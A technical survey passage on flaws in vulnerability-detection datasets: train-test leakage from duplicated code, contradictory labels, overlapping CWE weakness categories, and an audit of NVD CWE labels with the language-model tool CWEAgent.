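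Dataset builders often neglect to control for leakage between training and test data. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked 90 datasets for such controls and found that 49 do not address leakage, while five more use a random split without removing duplicates. Only 13 rely on a chronological split and three on a split by project. The team selected these datasets by hand, so the shares may differ across the field. Splitting by date or project takes no extra labelling, though it can shrink the training set or change the share of vulnerable functions.

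### How much leaked copies change the score

Croft and colleagues measured the effect of duplicated code with LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT. They trained and tested it on five random splits of each dataset, then removed every test function that had a clone with the same label in the training set.

| Dataset | Functions with a same-label clone | MCC with leaked copies | MCC without them |
|---|---|---|---|
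| BigVul | 17% | 0.830 | 0.829 |
| Devign | 10% | 0.284 | 0.244 |
| D2A | 98% | 0.774 | 0.141 |
| Juliet | 84% | 0.909 | 0.814 |

The D2A result was almost entirely due to memorisation. Without the leaked copies, the detector found 5% of the vulnerable functions, down from 63%. D2A labels individual lines, so the same function enters the dataset again each time the analyser flags another line in it. Each distinct function has 57 duplicates on average, and more than 94% of the dataset is type-1 clones. A random split therefore almost always puts copies of a test function in the training set.

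Juliet's clones come from its templates, which vary only small details such as the control flow or a literal value. The detector for Juliet lost less performance, perhaps because the remaining test programs still follow familiar patterns.

The BigVul result is harder to explain, because BigVul has more clones than Devign but removing duplicates hardly changed the detector's score. Functions without clones may be about as easy for the detector as those with clones. This would fit the finding by Risse and colleagues that simple word counts are enough for an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul. A stable score therefore does not prove that a detector has learned to recognise flaws.

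Croft and colleagues also removed clones only when their labels matched, so the repaired version of a test function could stay in the training set. Their experiment therefore does not measure the effect of this kind of leak, which is the most common in VulSpot.

Copies can also distort comparisons between models. In Allamanis's experiments with a model that predicts the next token in a program, larger versions gained more than smaller ones from duplicated files, probably because they could memorise more. A large detector may therefore beat a small one on a test set that contains copies of training code without being better on new code.

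*From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani, 2026) reports a similar effect in a related security task, finding passwords and keys left in source code. The MCC of one recurrent network fell from 0.92 to 0.77 without the leaked samples.

### The VulRepair re-test

*R+R* (Yadav and Wilson, 2025) re-tested VulRepair, a language model that writes repairs for vulnerable functions. The original paper reported that the generated repair exactly matched the developer's for 44% of functions. Yadav and Wilson became suspicious when they saw repairs that depended on information found only in the repaired code.

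VulRepair's data combines BigVul and CVEfixes, which contain many of the same functions. After removing repeats within each set, Yadav and Wilson found that 796 of the 1,615 test samples, or 49%, also appeared in the training set. They retrained the model on three versions of the data, with six random starting points for each:

| Data | Training samples | Test samples | Exact repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
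| Original | 6,776 | 1,706 | 40.4% |
| Shared samples removed from the test set | 5,183 | 819 | 13.2% |
| Shared samples removed from the training set | 4,387 | 1,615 | 8.9% |

If the model also repaired 13% of the unseen functions in the original test set, it must have repaired roughly two thirds of the shared ones to reach 40% overall. Yadav and Wilson attribute the gap between 13.2% and 8.9% to the smaller training set, although the two tests also use different functions. Three other models fell from 33–41% to below 10% in both tests.

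These results don't transfer directly to vulnerability detectors, which only have to choose between two answers. A repair model has to reproduce the developer's exact text, which is much easier if it has memorised that text.

Yadav and Wilson searched only for exact matches. In a published review of their paper, Haonan Li (2025) points out that this misses code that implements the same pattern but is written differently. Even the lower scores may therefore reflect some leakage.

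### The same code with contradictory labels

Some exact copies have opposite labels. Reverted fixes, unrepaired copies and late reports can cause these conflicts, and Croft and colleagues found two other causes. D2A's analyser can flag the same function in many commits. If one commit changes the flagged line and the others don't, the function gets both labels. In Juliet, some helper functions perform an unsafe operation but are dangerous only when another function passes them bad data, so identical helpers appear in both the vulnerable and the safe programs. Each label can be correct for its own program, but a detector given only the helper cannot distinguish the cases.

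To measure the effect, Croft and colleagues removed the copies labelled safe, which they had found to be the wrong ones in a manual check. They cleaned first only the test set and then the training set as well:

| Dataset | Functions with a contradictory copy | MCC, original data | MCC, clean test set | MCC, clean training and test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.1% | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.833 |
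| Devign | 0.9% | 0.285 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| D2A | 47% | 0 | 0 | 0.748 |
| Juliet | 25% | 0.910 | 0.987 | 0.999 |

Only the improvements on D2A and Juliet are statistically significant. In the original D2A data, the same code was usually labelled safe more often than vulnerable, so the detector learned to predict "safe" and found no vulnerable functions. Cleaning the training data raised its MCC to 0.748. Most of this gain must come from memorised copies, since the MCC without leaked copies is only 0.141.

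Merging datasets makes conflicting labels much more common. Ignoring differences in comments and spacing, Zhang and Chen found 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable across BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. Of these, 2,707 (10.5%) also appear with a safe label, and for 2,210 of them the conflict is between datasets. One reason may be that the teams collected their data at different times, so one team labelled a function safe before its flaw was reported and another labelled it vulnerable afterwards. The teams also used different rules to decide which changed functions to label vulnerable.

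When copies of a function have conflicting labels, DiverseVul keeps the vulnerable label, as Croft and colleagues did in their experiment. This works if most conflicts come from flaws that nobody had reported yet, but it preserves false labels from tangled commits. In a merged dataset, a wrong BigVul label would override a correct safe label from another source. VulSpot keeps the copy with the earliest CVE date and marks the conflict so that users can exclude the function. Zhang and Chen keep the label that their tests support and drop the function if the tests are inconclusive.

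Testing is the best of these options if the builder can afford it. VulValidate costs about USD 1.70 per function, so auditing 2,707 conflicts would cost around USD 4,600. If that is too expensive, it is safer to drop every copy of the function, since the conflicts make up only a small part of the data.

### A procedure for merging datasets

Merged datasets need particular care because many of them draw on the same sources. Li and colleagues found, for example, that 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions also appear in DiverseVul. The following steps combine the methods above:

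1. Put all the datasets into one format. Record the source dataset, project, file, commit, CVE, dates and original labels for every function. Give each project a single name, since Zhang and Chen's merged data still lists `linux` and `linux-2.6` separately.

2. Remove incomplete functions and check for pairs whose old and new versions are identical. Li and colleagues found 180,241 such pairs in seven datasets. Nearly all came from BigVul, where most are functions that the fix did not touch. They can serve as safe examples but not as repairs.

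3. Strip comments and spacing from a working copy of each function, hash the result, and group the exact copies across all datasets. Keep the original code for training.

4. Resolve contradictory labels before deleting any copies. Otherwise the surviving label may depend only on the order in which the program read the files. Compare the vulnerable functions with all the repaired ones too, because Li and colleagues found 973 vulnerable functions that matched the repaired version from another pair.

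5. Reduce each group of exact copies to one function. Keep its earliest date and all of its weakness labels, since BigVul and CVEfixes sometimes give the same code different CWEs.

6. Search the merged data for near-duplicates and give each group an identifier. Link every vulnerable function to its repaired version directly, because the search can miss short pairs such as the two versions of `read_name`.

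7. Split the data by date, keeping each commit and each group of near-duplicates on one side. If similarities chain too many functions into one huge group, follow VulSpot and drop the related functions from the later part instead. Set some whole projects aside as a second test set.

8. If the detector will also face an outside benchmark, remove any overlap from the training data. Removing it from the benchmark would make the scores incomparable with earlier ones.

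9. Search for near-duplicates between the finished training and test sets, and report how many test functions have one. Then test a simple program that gives each function the label of its most similar training function. Allamanis recommends such a baseline because an unusually good score suggests that duplicates remain.

10. Publish the group identifiers, the split and the number of functions left after each step, so that users can see how much each rule removed.

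## How weakness categories overlap

When two datasets give the same function different CWE labels, one label may be wrong, or both may be right because the categories in MITRE's catalogue overlap. A flaw may fit both a broad category and a narrower one inside it, or one category for its cause and another for its effect. A detector that must choose exactly one weakness type will lose points when it picks a correct category that differs from the dataset's label.

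### The structure of the catalogue

CWE contains over 900 weaknesses at four levels of detail. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* distinguishes most of these levels by how many of five dimensions an entry specifies: behaviour, property, resource, language and technology.

| Level | Description | Dimensions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most abstract kind of mistake | – | CWE-682, incorrect calculation |
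| Class | Abstract, usually independent of language and technology | 1–2 | CWE-119, memory access outside a buffer |
| Base | Detailed enough to suggest how to find and prevent the flaw | 2–3 | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write |
| Variant | Usually tied to a language or technology | 3–5 | CWE-121, stack-based buffer overflow |

CWE-121 is a child of CWE-787, which is a child of CWE-119. A parent and child can be at the same level of abstraction. CWE-119 and its parent are both classes, and CWE-787 is a base with children that are also bases, such as CWE-120, which covers copying into a buffer without checking the input's size.

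The catalogue also has categories, such as CWE-1218 (memory buffer errors), which collect related entries but are not weaknesses themselves. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October, calls them groupings.

A view selects and arranges entries for a particular audience. View-1000 contains every weakness, in a deep tree under ten pillars. View-699 arranges about 400 for software developers, and View-1003 covers the roughly 130 most common in the NVD. The views sometimes nest the same entries differently. In View-1000, CWE-120 is a child of CWE-787, but in View-1003 both are children of CWE-119. Anyone who compares labels by their place in the tree therefore has to state which view and version they used.

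Four relations connect the entries. ChildOf links a weakness to a more general one, and PeerOf links it to a similar one. CanPrecede means one weakness can lead to another. The Requires relation links a compound weakness to the parts that must all be present. Version 5.0 also mentions a relation called Overlaps, for similar weaknesses that a user may want to compare.

MITRE's *CVE CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* explains how to choose a label for a real vulnerability. The label should name the root cause at base or variant level, or at class level only if no accurate base or variant exists, and should never be a category. Identifying the root cause takes some interpretation because CVE descriptions often focus on what an attacker needs ("unauthenticated remote attacker") or achieves ("execute malicious code") rather than on the mistake in the code ("improper bounds check").

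Each entry also has a mapping label that indicates whether it suits real vulnerabilities:

| Entry | Level | Mapping label |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-119, memory access outside a buffer | Class | Discouraged |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | Base | Allowed |
| CWE-190, integer overflow | Base | Allowed |
| CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information | Class | Discouraged |
| CWE-680, integer overflow to buffer overflow | Named chain | Discouraged |
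| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | Base | Allowed with review |

The most specific label for a vulnerability can differ from the label for its root cause. For example, CWE-787 covers out-of-bounds writes, but an earlier mistake usually leads to the write. In its *CWE-787* entry, MITRE therefore advises labellers to consider which errors led to the write. Two careful labellers could follow this advice and still choose different errors as the root cause.

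### One category contains another

The overflow in `read_name` fits both CWE-787 and the broader CWE-119. *ThreatZoom* (Aghaei, Shadid and Al-Shaer, 2020) calls CWEs "non-disjoint classes" because each entry inherits the characteristics of its parents. Under MITRE's rule, CWE-787 is the preferred label, but many datasets contain both.

Public records sometimes use both CWE-119 and the narrower CWE-787 for one flaw. CVE-2020-7551 is a memory error in the industrial control software IGSS, and its description uses the label CWE-119. CIRCL's *CWE-787*, a list kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, also includes this flaw. The description mentions only a malicious configuration file and does not specify whether the program reads or writes outside the buffer.

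Loose terminology adds to the confusion. According to MITRE's *CWE-119*, some people use "buffer overflow" only for a write past the end of a buffer, while others include reads past the end, or any access before the start or past the end. A labeller who sees only this phrase in a commit message can't tell which category the developer meant.

MITRE warns that people often misuse the broad CWE-119 label when a report contains little information (mapping note, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-119*). The choice between CWE-119 and CWE-787 may therefore depend on how much the reporter wrote down, and a detector cannot learn that from the code.

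### One weakness causes another

Suppose the packet library reads a number called `count` from a packet, reserves 32 bytes for each of that many records, and clears them:

```c
uint32_t size = count * 32u;               /* can wrap around: CWE-190 */
char *table = malloc(size);
for (uint32_t i = 0; i < count; i++)
    memset(table + 32 * (size_t)i, 0, 32); /* can write past the end: CWE-787 */
```

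An unsigned 32-bit integer can't exceed 4,294,967,295. If `count` is 134,217,729 and each record takes 32 bytes, the total size should be 4,294,967,328 bytes, but it wraps around to 32. The program then reserves space for only one record, and the second pass of the loop writes past the end. Rejecting large counts before the multiplication would prevent both the integer overflow and the out-of-bounds write.

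MITRE's *Chains and Composites* calls such a sequence a chain. The integer overflow is the primary weakness, or root cause, and the out-of-bounds write is the resultant weakness. A tool that checks arithmetic would report CWE-190 on the first line, a tool that checks memory access would report CWE-787 on the last, and, as MITRE points out, both would be right.

The way a team finds flaws therefore affects its labels. AddressSanitizer would stop this program at the `memset` call, and MITRE notes that such tools report the error condition but not the original mistake. Weakness labels taken directly from sanitizer reports tend to describe consequences, while labels based on the repaired lines more often describe causes.

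Some chains are so common that MITRE gave them their own numbers. This one, integer overflow to buffer overflow, is CWE-680. (MITRE's chain report misnumbers it once as CWE-690, and its glossary once as CWE-691.) Still, MITRE's *CWE-680* discourages using the combined number for real vulnerabilities and recommends labelling each weakness in the chain separately, which a dataset with one label per function cannot do.

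Chains can be longer. In CVE-2025-27363, a font library incorrectly converts a signed number to an unsigned one (CWE-195). This makes a calculation wrap around (CWE-190), so the library allocates too small a buffer (CWE-131) and writes past its end (CWE-787). MITRE also gives an example in which a single `memcpy` call involves five CWEs, because the program passes an unchecked error code of -1 as the number of bytes to copy.

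Many causes can lead to the same consequence. MITRE lists 12 weaknesses that CWE-119 can follow, including off-by-one errors and missing input validation. Some of these links are recorded only for a label's parent. For example, the catalogue links CWE-190 to CWE-119 but not directly to CWE-787, a child of CWE-119, so a script that searches for links has to check each label's parents as well.

### Flaws that need several weaknesses at once

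A composite is a vulnerability that exists only if several weaknesses occur together. Suppose a program with high privileges writes to a temporary file, and an attacker replaces that file with a symbolic link, which redirects the program to another file. MITRE lists this as CWE-61, with four components:

- CWE-340: the file name is predictable.
- CWE-732: the permissions are too loose.
- CWE-362: the attacker can act between two of the program's steps.
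- CWE-386: the name doesn't always refer to the same file.

An attack may depend on several weaknesses at once, such as a predictable file name and loose permissions, and removing any one of them can prevent it. One developer might choose a random file name, and another might tighten the permissions. If labellers work from the fixing commits, they could give the same flaw different labels because the developers repaired different parts of it.

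Even the catalogue's maintainers have found some entries hard to classify. In *The Evolution of the CWE Development and Research Views*, Christey (2008) discusses CWE-568, a Java weakness in which a clean-up method fails to call the superclass's version. It has two parent categories, one for failing to follow a specification and one for releasing resources improperly. According to Christey, it could be a composite of the two or a chain in which the first leads to the second.

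### Neighbouring categories share a code pattern

Out-of-bounds reads and writes often come from the same mistake. In these two lines, `i` and `len` are signed integers, and the programmer has checked only the upper limit:

```c
if (i < len) value = table[i];   /* negative i: CWE-125 */
if (i < len) table[i] = value;   /* negative i: CWE-787 */
```

Adding the same check, such as `i >= 0` on an array index, can fix both an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) and an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). The two categories share a parent, CWE-119, and MITRE lists the same four pointer errors as possible causes of each. MITRE also gives examples of both from the reference code for the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip. The code lacked length checks on some data, which let an attacker read two bytes past a buffer in the CWE-125 example and write two bytes in the CWE-787 example.

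One statement can also both read and write out of bounds. If nothing has checked that the packet contains `len` bytes, the `memcpy` in `read_name` may read past the end of the packet while it writes past the end of the buffer.

The code usually shows whether a faulty access is a read or a write, so better training could help a detector stop confusing the two. Better training can't resolve confusion between CWE-119 and CWE-787 if the labellers had no consistent rule for choosing between them.

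### A label names an effect

CWE-200 covers the exposure of sensitive information. MITRE intends it for mistakes in code that handles such information directly, such as a web page that displays a customer's card number unnecessarily. But many people use it for any flaw that lets an attacker read something secret. In *CWE-200*, MITRE objects that this broader use describes an impact, not a root cause, and that over 400 CWE weaknesses can lead to a loss of confidentiality.

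According to the description of CVE-2023-48410, which GCVE republishes, a missing bounds check in the function `cd_ParseMsg` allows an out-of-bounds read, which could lead to information disclosure. The record is labelled CWE-125, as MITRE recommends, but a labeller who went by the information disclosure would have chosen CWE-200.

Effect labels also make a class harder to learn. If a dataset puts both memory errors in C and web pages that print passwords under CWE-200, the examples in that class may share no code pattern. Functions with nearly identical out-of-bounds reads are then split between two classes.

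### The ceiling on single-label accuracy

Suppose a dataset contains many functions with the integer overflow shown above, and nothing in the code indicates which label each one received. A share $q$ of them has the label CWE-190 and the rest have CWE-787. If the model gives CWE-190 a probability of $p$ and CWE-787 the remaining $1-p$, its average cross-entropy loss is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p).$$

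Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p} = 0, \qquad \text{so } p = q.$$

With an even split, the loss is lowest, at $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), when the model gives each class a probability of 0.5. A model that gives CWE-190 a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 1.52, so training pushes it back towards 0.5 even though CWE-190 correctly describes all of these functions.

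To produce a single answer, the model has to pick one of the classes. Whichever it picks, it will match half the labels on average. More generally, the highest exact-match accuracy that any model can expect is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_c P(c \mid x),$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of functions with pattern $x$ and $P(c \mid x)$ is the share of those with label $c$. If 700 of 1,000 test functions have predictable labels and the other 300 are split evenly between two, the ceiling is 700 + 150 correct answers, or 85%. A larger model or more training data of the same kind would not raise it.

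A model can exceed this ceiling only if its input contains clues to the labeller's choice, and those clues may be unrelated to the flaw. For example, MITRE's list of the labels that the NVD used from 2008 to 2016 does not include CWE-787, so an out-of-bounds write recorded in those years probably has another label, such as CWE-119, unless someone updated it later. A detector could raise its score by learning to associate older coding styles with CWE-119 and newer ones with CWE-787, without getting better at distinguishing kinds of flaw.

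### Overlap is not the same as label error

Yadav and Wilson give two reasons why identical code can have different labels: either the classes are not mutually exclusive, or at most one of the labels is right. If a missing capacity check is labeled "race condition", as in the zstd case, an auditor can resolve the conflict by replacing the label. But if one copy of the integer overflow is labeled CWE-190 and another CWE-787, an auditor could confirm both labels. The conflict would remain until the dataset's builders decided which weakness in the chain to label, or allowed several labels.

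Yadav and Wilson counted samples in VulRepair's data that had the same vulnerable code and the same repair as another sample but a different CWE. Each sample includes its CWE label, so they removed the labels and searched for exact copies again. They found 265 more duplicates in the training set, 20 more in the test set and 127 more shared between the two.

These counts do not separate overlap from error. Some of the differences arose because the NVD's data changed between the creation of BigVul and that of CVEfixes. The counts are also a minimum, since the search found only exact copies.

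### Evidence from trained models

Overlap clearly limits accuracy in theory, but there is little direct evidence of how much it affects detectors that analyze code, partly because few detectors predict weakness types.

Most research on similarity between classes does not address overlap between weakness categories. *Investigating the impact of vulnerability datasets on deep learning-based vulnerability detectors* (Liu et al., 2022) used four datasets and four detectors, and measured the distances between vector representations of vulnerable and safe code rather than of different CWEs. According to the abstract, detectors did better on their original test set when the two classes were less alike, but the paper's list of contributions gives the opposite result. The abstract's version fits the paper's reasoning that very different classes should be easier to tell apart. Either result is only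 indirect evidence about confusion between weakness types.

Models that classify the text of CVE descriptions provide more evidence. Aghaei and colleagues cite an earlier classifier whose accuracy fell from 99.8% with two weakness types to 75.5% with ten. Overlap may have contributed, but choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two even when the classes don't overlap.

Their own model, ThreatZoom, gives a better indication because they scored it at two levels of detail. On CVEs that MITRE had labelled, it was 75% accurate with narrow classes and 90% accurate with broad ones. If every mistake at the broad level was also a mistake at the narrow level, about 60% of the narrow mistakes were still in the right broad class. On the NVD's labels, accuracy rose only from 92% to 94%, so by the same calculation 25% of the narrow mistakes were in the right broad class.

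This pattern could mean that related categories are hard to separate, but scarce data could also explain it. MITRE had labelled only 2,553 CVEs across 364 classes, an average of seven per class. ThreatZoom also did not use the code, so its mistakes may come from vague descriptions.

A more direct test would be to sort a vulnerability detector's mistakes by how the predicted CWE relates to the listed one: parent or child, cause or consequence, sibling, or unrelated. Reviewers could then examine a sample from each group without knowing which label came from the dataset. If they accepted both labels in most cases, the disagreement would come from overlap between the classes rather than from the detector.

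## Checking the weakness labels in the National Vulnerability Database

Datasets that label each vulnerable function with a weakness type usually copy the type from the CVE record. If that type is wrong, every function taken from the fix is mislabeled. These errors are hard to count because the categories overlap, so a label that isn't the best one may still be defensible. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, audited 15,556 open-source CVEs and tried to separate imprecise labels from wrong ones. About half of the labels matched the most specific type their tool could support from the code, but the team confirmed only 2.8% as wrong.

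### Who assigns the labels

Each CVE comes from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers. CNAs include software vendors, GitHub and MITRE. The CNA supplies the description and can choose a CWE label. MITRE's project lead Alec Summers says in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026) that a growing majority of records now include such a label.

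Analysts at the NVD may then add their own label. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes how an analyst reads the linked references, searches the web for more information and picks a CWE from View-1003. A second team member checks the choice before publication. View-1003 is a small subset of the CWE catalogue and often lacks the most specific weakness. Analysts mostly rely on the description and the linked references, according to NIST's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels*.

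Since November 2019, the NVD has displayed the CNA's label next to its own, so one record can have two different labels. NIST compares the two on each CNA's 40 most recent CVEs with a CWE. If at least 95% of the labels match, NIST treats that CNA's labels as equal to its own and may check as few as one in ten.

This score can change quickly because the sample is small. GitHub's labels agreed with NIST's in 35 of 40 cases in *CWE Statistics for GitHub, Inc. as of 03/07/2025* (NIST, 2025), and in 33 of 40 a day later. Labels from the security company VulnCheck agreed in 25 of 42 cases in *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (NIST, 2026). Some of the VulnCheck mismatches seem to occur because one label names the cause and the other names the effect. For CVE-2026-41361, VulnCheck chose CWE-184 (an incomplete list of forbidden inputs), while NIST chose CWE-918 (tricking a server into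 sending requests), which an incomplete list can make possible.

Even perfect agreement between the CNA and the analyst would not prove that the labels are right, because both may have relied on the same vague description.

A dataset builder who downloads these records gets the labels as they stood that day. Unless the builder also saves who chose each label and when, users of the dataset can't tell a vendor's label from an analyst's.

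### How CWEAgent checks a label

Nong and colleagues' tool, CWEAgent, uses language models to infer a weakness type from the evidence and then compares it with the existing label. The tool relies on MITRE's catalogue. They did not train it on NVD labels, since it might have learned the errors they wanted to find.

A direct comparison of a CVE description with the catalogue entries would favour shared words such as "information exposure", which often name only an effect of the flaw. CWEAgent therefore describes both the flaw and the catalogue entry in the same eight fields, a format that Nong and colleagues call a seclometry. The table shortens their entry for CWE-787 and shows how the fields might look for CVE-2022-1160, a flaw in the text editor Vim:

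| Field | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | CVE-2022-1160 (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A write before the start or past the end of a buffer | A read past the end of a copied line |
| Root cause | Missing or incorrect bounds check on a write | The copied line has no closing zero byte |
| Trigger conditions | Data longer than the buffer, or a bad index | Vim runs a crafted script |
| Violated rule | Writes must stay inside the buffer | Reads must stay inside the buffer |
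| Effects | Corrupted memory, crashes, code execution | A crash, or exposure of nearby memory |
| Typical code | Loops without a boundary check, `strcpy` | `strlen` on unterminated text |
| Sources and sinks | From a packet or file to an array index | From a script to `strlen` |
| Boundaries | Not an out-of-bounds read | Not a write |

The audit has five steps:

1. Prepare the catalogue. A language model fills in the fields for the 842 CWEs that MITRE allows for labelling. It then groups the entries eight times, once for each field.

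2. Collect evidence. For each CVE, an agent reads the description, advisories, patch and source code, and can run the static analyser CodeQL. It fills in the same eight fields. To keep it from copying the existing label, Nong and colleagues gave it the CVE record from before anyone assigned a CWE, and archived copies of web pages where they could find them.

3. Narrow the choice. A second agent picks up to two groups in each field and keeps only the CWEs that appear in the chosen groups for all eight.

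4. Score the remaining CWEs from 0 to 100. A CWE loses points if the evidence conflicts with its boundaries. If the result is uncertain, the second agent requests specific evidence from the first, for up to three rounds in total.

5. Judge the existing label. A separate model, the "Arbitrator", compares it with the predicted CWE and the evidence.

Separating the last step from the prediction matters because a mismatch can occur when the existing label is wrong, when the tool is wrong, or when both labels are defensible.

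| Outcome | Meaning | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The existing label and the prediction are the same | 7,732 | 49.7% |
| Overlap | One label is broader, narrower or adjacent | 3,890 | 25.0% |
| Defensible alternative | The labels describe the flaw differently, such as by cause and by effect | 990 | 6.4% |
| Contradicted | The evidence does not support the existing label | 564 | 3.6% |
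| Tool error | The existing label is right and the prediction is wrong | 2,380 | 15.3% |

Two of the researchers then checked all 564 contradicted labels against the patches and advisories. They confirmed 434 as wrong and rejected the other 130 flags. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.87.

### Six kinds of wrong label

Nong and colleagues sorted the 434 confirmed errors into six patterns and a small remainder:

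| Pattern | Share | Example | Existing label | Label that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence instead of cause | 23.1% | CVE-2026-26014 | CWE-200, information exposure | CWE-323, nonce reuse |
| Wrong sub-type in the right family | 21.3% | CVE-2022-1160 | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | CWE-125, out-of-bounds read |
| Wrong interpreter for injected input | 19.5% | CVE-2026-28211 | CWE-943, data query injection | CWE-95, eval injection |
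| Confused access controls | 15.3% | CVE-2024-25618 | CWE-306, missing authentication | CWE-287, improper authentication |
| Discouraged or prohibited label in the wrong branch | 10.3% | CVE-2023-0565 | CWE-840, business logic errors | CWE-1287, improper validation of input type |
| Unsupported extra label | 7.8% | CVE-2024-25639 | CWE-77, command injection, beside two correct labels | CWE-79 and CWE-80, cross-site scripting |
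| Other file and path errors | 3.9% | – | – | – |

(The published shares add up to 101.2%.)

CVE-2026-26014 is a mistake in the use of AES-GCM, a method of encrypting and authenticating messages. Each message needs a nonce, a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. The affected program picked its nonces at random, so two messages could get the same one. An attacker who sees a repeat can recover the authentication key and forge messages. Its label, CWE-200, describes the exposed key, but the mistake in the code is the repeated nonce. A researcher who searched for the nonce-reuse label would miss this case.

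The description of CVE-2022-1160 reports only a "heap buffer overflow" in the function `get_one_sourceline`. AddressSanitizer's output is more specific. It records a one-byte read past the buffer inside `strlen`, which counts the characters in a text until it reaches a zero byte. Vim had copied a line without adding that byte, so `strlen` kept reading. The repair adds it:

```c
/* the added terminator */
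buf[ga.ga_len++] = NUL;
```

AddressSanitizer uses the name "heap-buffer-overflow" for out-of-bounds reads as well as writes, but in MITRE's catalogue, CWE-122 (heap-based buffer overflow) is a kind of out-of-bounds write. View-1003 does not include CWE-122, and the NVD uses its parent, CWE-787, instead. A report that uses only AddressSanitizer's term can therefore lead to an out-of-bounds read being wrongly labelled CWE-787.

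Even the corrected label is debatable. CWE-125 describes the faulty read, but the root cause is arguably the missing zero byte, which falls under MITRE's CWE-170 (improper null termination).

In CVE-2026-28211, a program passed text from a log file to Python's `eval`, which runs it as code. The vulnerability is labelled as an attack on database queries, but the program made none. In CVE-2024-25618, an outside login service checked the user's identity, but the application then attached that identity to any existing account with the same e-mail address. The CNA had labelled this CWE-287 (improper authentication), and the NVD wrongly added CWE-306 (missing authentication for critical function). MITRE has since added CWE-1470 (improper external identity verification), which may fit better than either.

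The NVD's analysts also added a wrong label to CVE-2024-42477. The record already had the correct CWE-125 when it appeared on 12 August 2024. Three days later, an analyst added CWE-401, which covers programs that fail to release memory. The flaw "leaks" memory only in the sense that it lets an attacker read the memory's contents. Summers gives "memory leak" as an example of a phrase with several distinct meanings, and this ambiguity may have caused the error.

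A short list of replacement rules would not fix most of these errors. The 434 corrections include 384 different pairs of old and new labels, and the ten most common pairs cover only 11.5% of the corrections. Only the change from out-of-bounds write to out-of-bounds read is notably common.

### Variation by weakness type

| Existing label | CVEs | Exact match | Exact or defensible | Contradicted | Tool error |
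|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 2,506 | 89.1% | 93.3% | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| CWE-125, out-of-bounds read | 635 | 77.6% | 92.4% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| CWE-190, integer overflow | 230 | 68.3% | 83.9% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | 344 | 47.1% | 88.1% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow | 201 | 44.3% | 79.6% | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | 250 | 26.4% | 58.0% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
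| CWE-416, use-after-free | 298 | 21.8% | 93.3% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| CWE-20, improper input validation | 461 | 0% | 65.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% |
| CWE-200, information exposure | 448 | 0% | 75.5% | 4.5% | 19.6% |

(The contradicted labels here include those that the manual review later rejected.)

CWE-122 has by far the highest share of contradicted labels in this table. Since View-1003 does not include CWE-122, most of these labels probably come from CNAs rather than NVD analysts. CNAs may have applied some of them to out-of-bounds reads based on AddressSanitizer's wording, as could have happened with the Vim flaw.

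Labels with a low exact-match rate aren't always poor. Only 22% of use-after-free labels match exactly, but 93% are defensible. Nong and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses having valid labels at several levels of detail. A use-after-free also often results from an earlier mistake, such as a race condition, which the tool may have identified as the cause instead. The low rate for CWE-863 is partly due to errors by the tool, which was wrong on nearly 40% of those CVEs.

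For C and C++, which most detector research uses, 42.5% of the labels match exactly and 82.1% are exact or defensible. For PHP, the figures are 66.0% and 85.2%, mainly because more of its flaws belong to types with standard names, such as cross-site scripting. Linux kernel labels match in only 30.6% of cases, which matters for datasets like VulSpot that consist mostly of kernel code.

### Variation by issuing organisation

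| CNA | CVEs | Exact match | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordfence | 79 | 83.5% | 0% |
| huntr (its first programme) | 1,526 | 63.1% | 4.5% |
| MITRE | 3,574 | 48.6% | 4.1% |
| GitHub | 7,599 | 45.9% | 3.5% |
| Red Hat | 324 | 39.2% | 2.5% |

Nong and colleagues call the CNA the strongest signal of label quality and report a spread of about 70 percentage points between CNAs. But among the 15 CNAs they list results for, the exact-match rate ranges from 39% to 84%, a spread of about 44 points. This is smaller than the difference in exact-match rate between cross-site scripting and use-after-free.

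The differences between CNAs may also reflect the types of flaw they handle. Wordfence specialises in WordPress plugins, where cross-site scripting is common, and its exact-match rate is close to the 89% rate for that weakness. Nong and colleagues use flaw types to explain differences between projects and languages, but do not make the same comparison for CNAs. None of the labels on Wordfence's 79 CVEs were contradicted, but with so few CVEs the true rate of contradicted labels could still be as high as 4.6%.

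A CVE's weakness label may have been added by an NVD analyst rather than the CNA that issued the CVE. Anyone who wants to use the source as a sign of label quality should record who supplied each label and compare sources within one weakness type.

Weakness labels are about equally accurate across severity levels. The evidence contradicts 3.5% of labels on critical vulnerabilities, 3.8% on high-severity ones, 3.7% on medium and 3.1% on low. The share is 3.7% for the 241 CVEs with a published exploit in the Exploit-DB collection. Keeping only severe or exploitable flaws would therefore shrink a dataset without making its weakness labels noticeably more accurate.

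### How far to trust the headline figures

The exact-match rate of 49.7% makes the labels look worse than they are. CWEAgent can predict only the 842 CWE entries that MITRE allows, so it can never match the labels of the 2,536 CVEs (over 16%) that have an entry MITRE discourages or prohibits. Without those CVEs, the rate is 59% (7,732 of 13,020).

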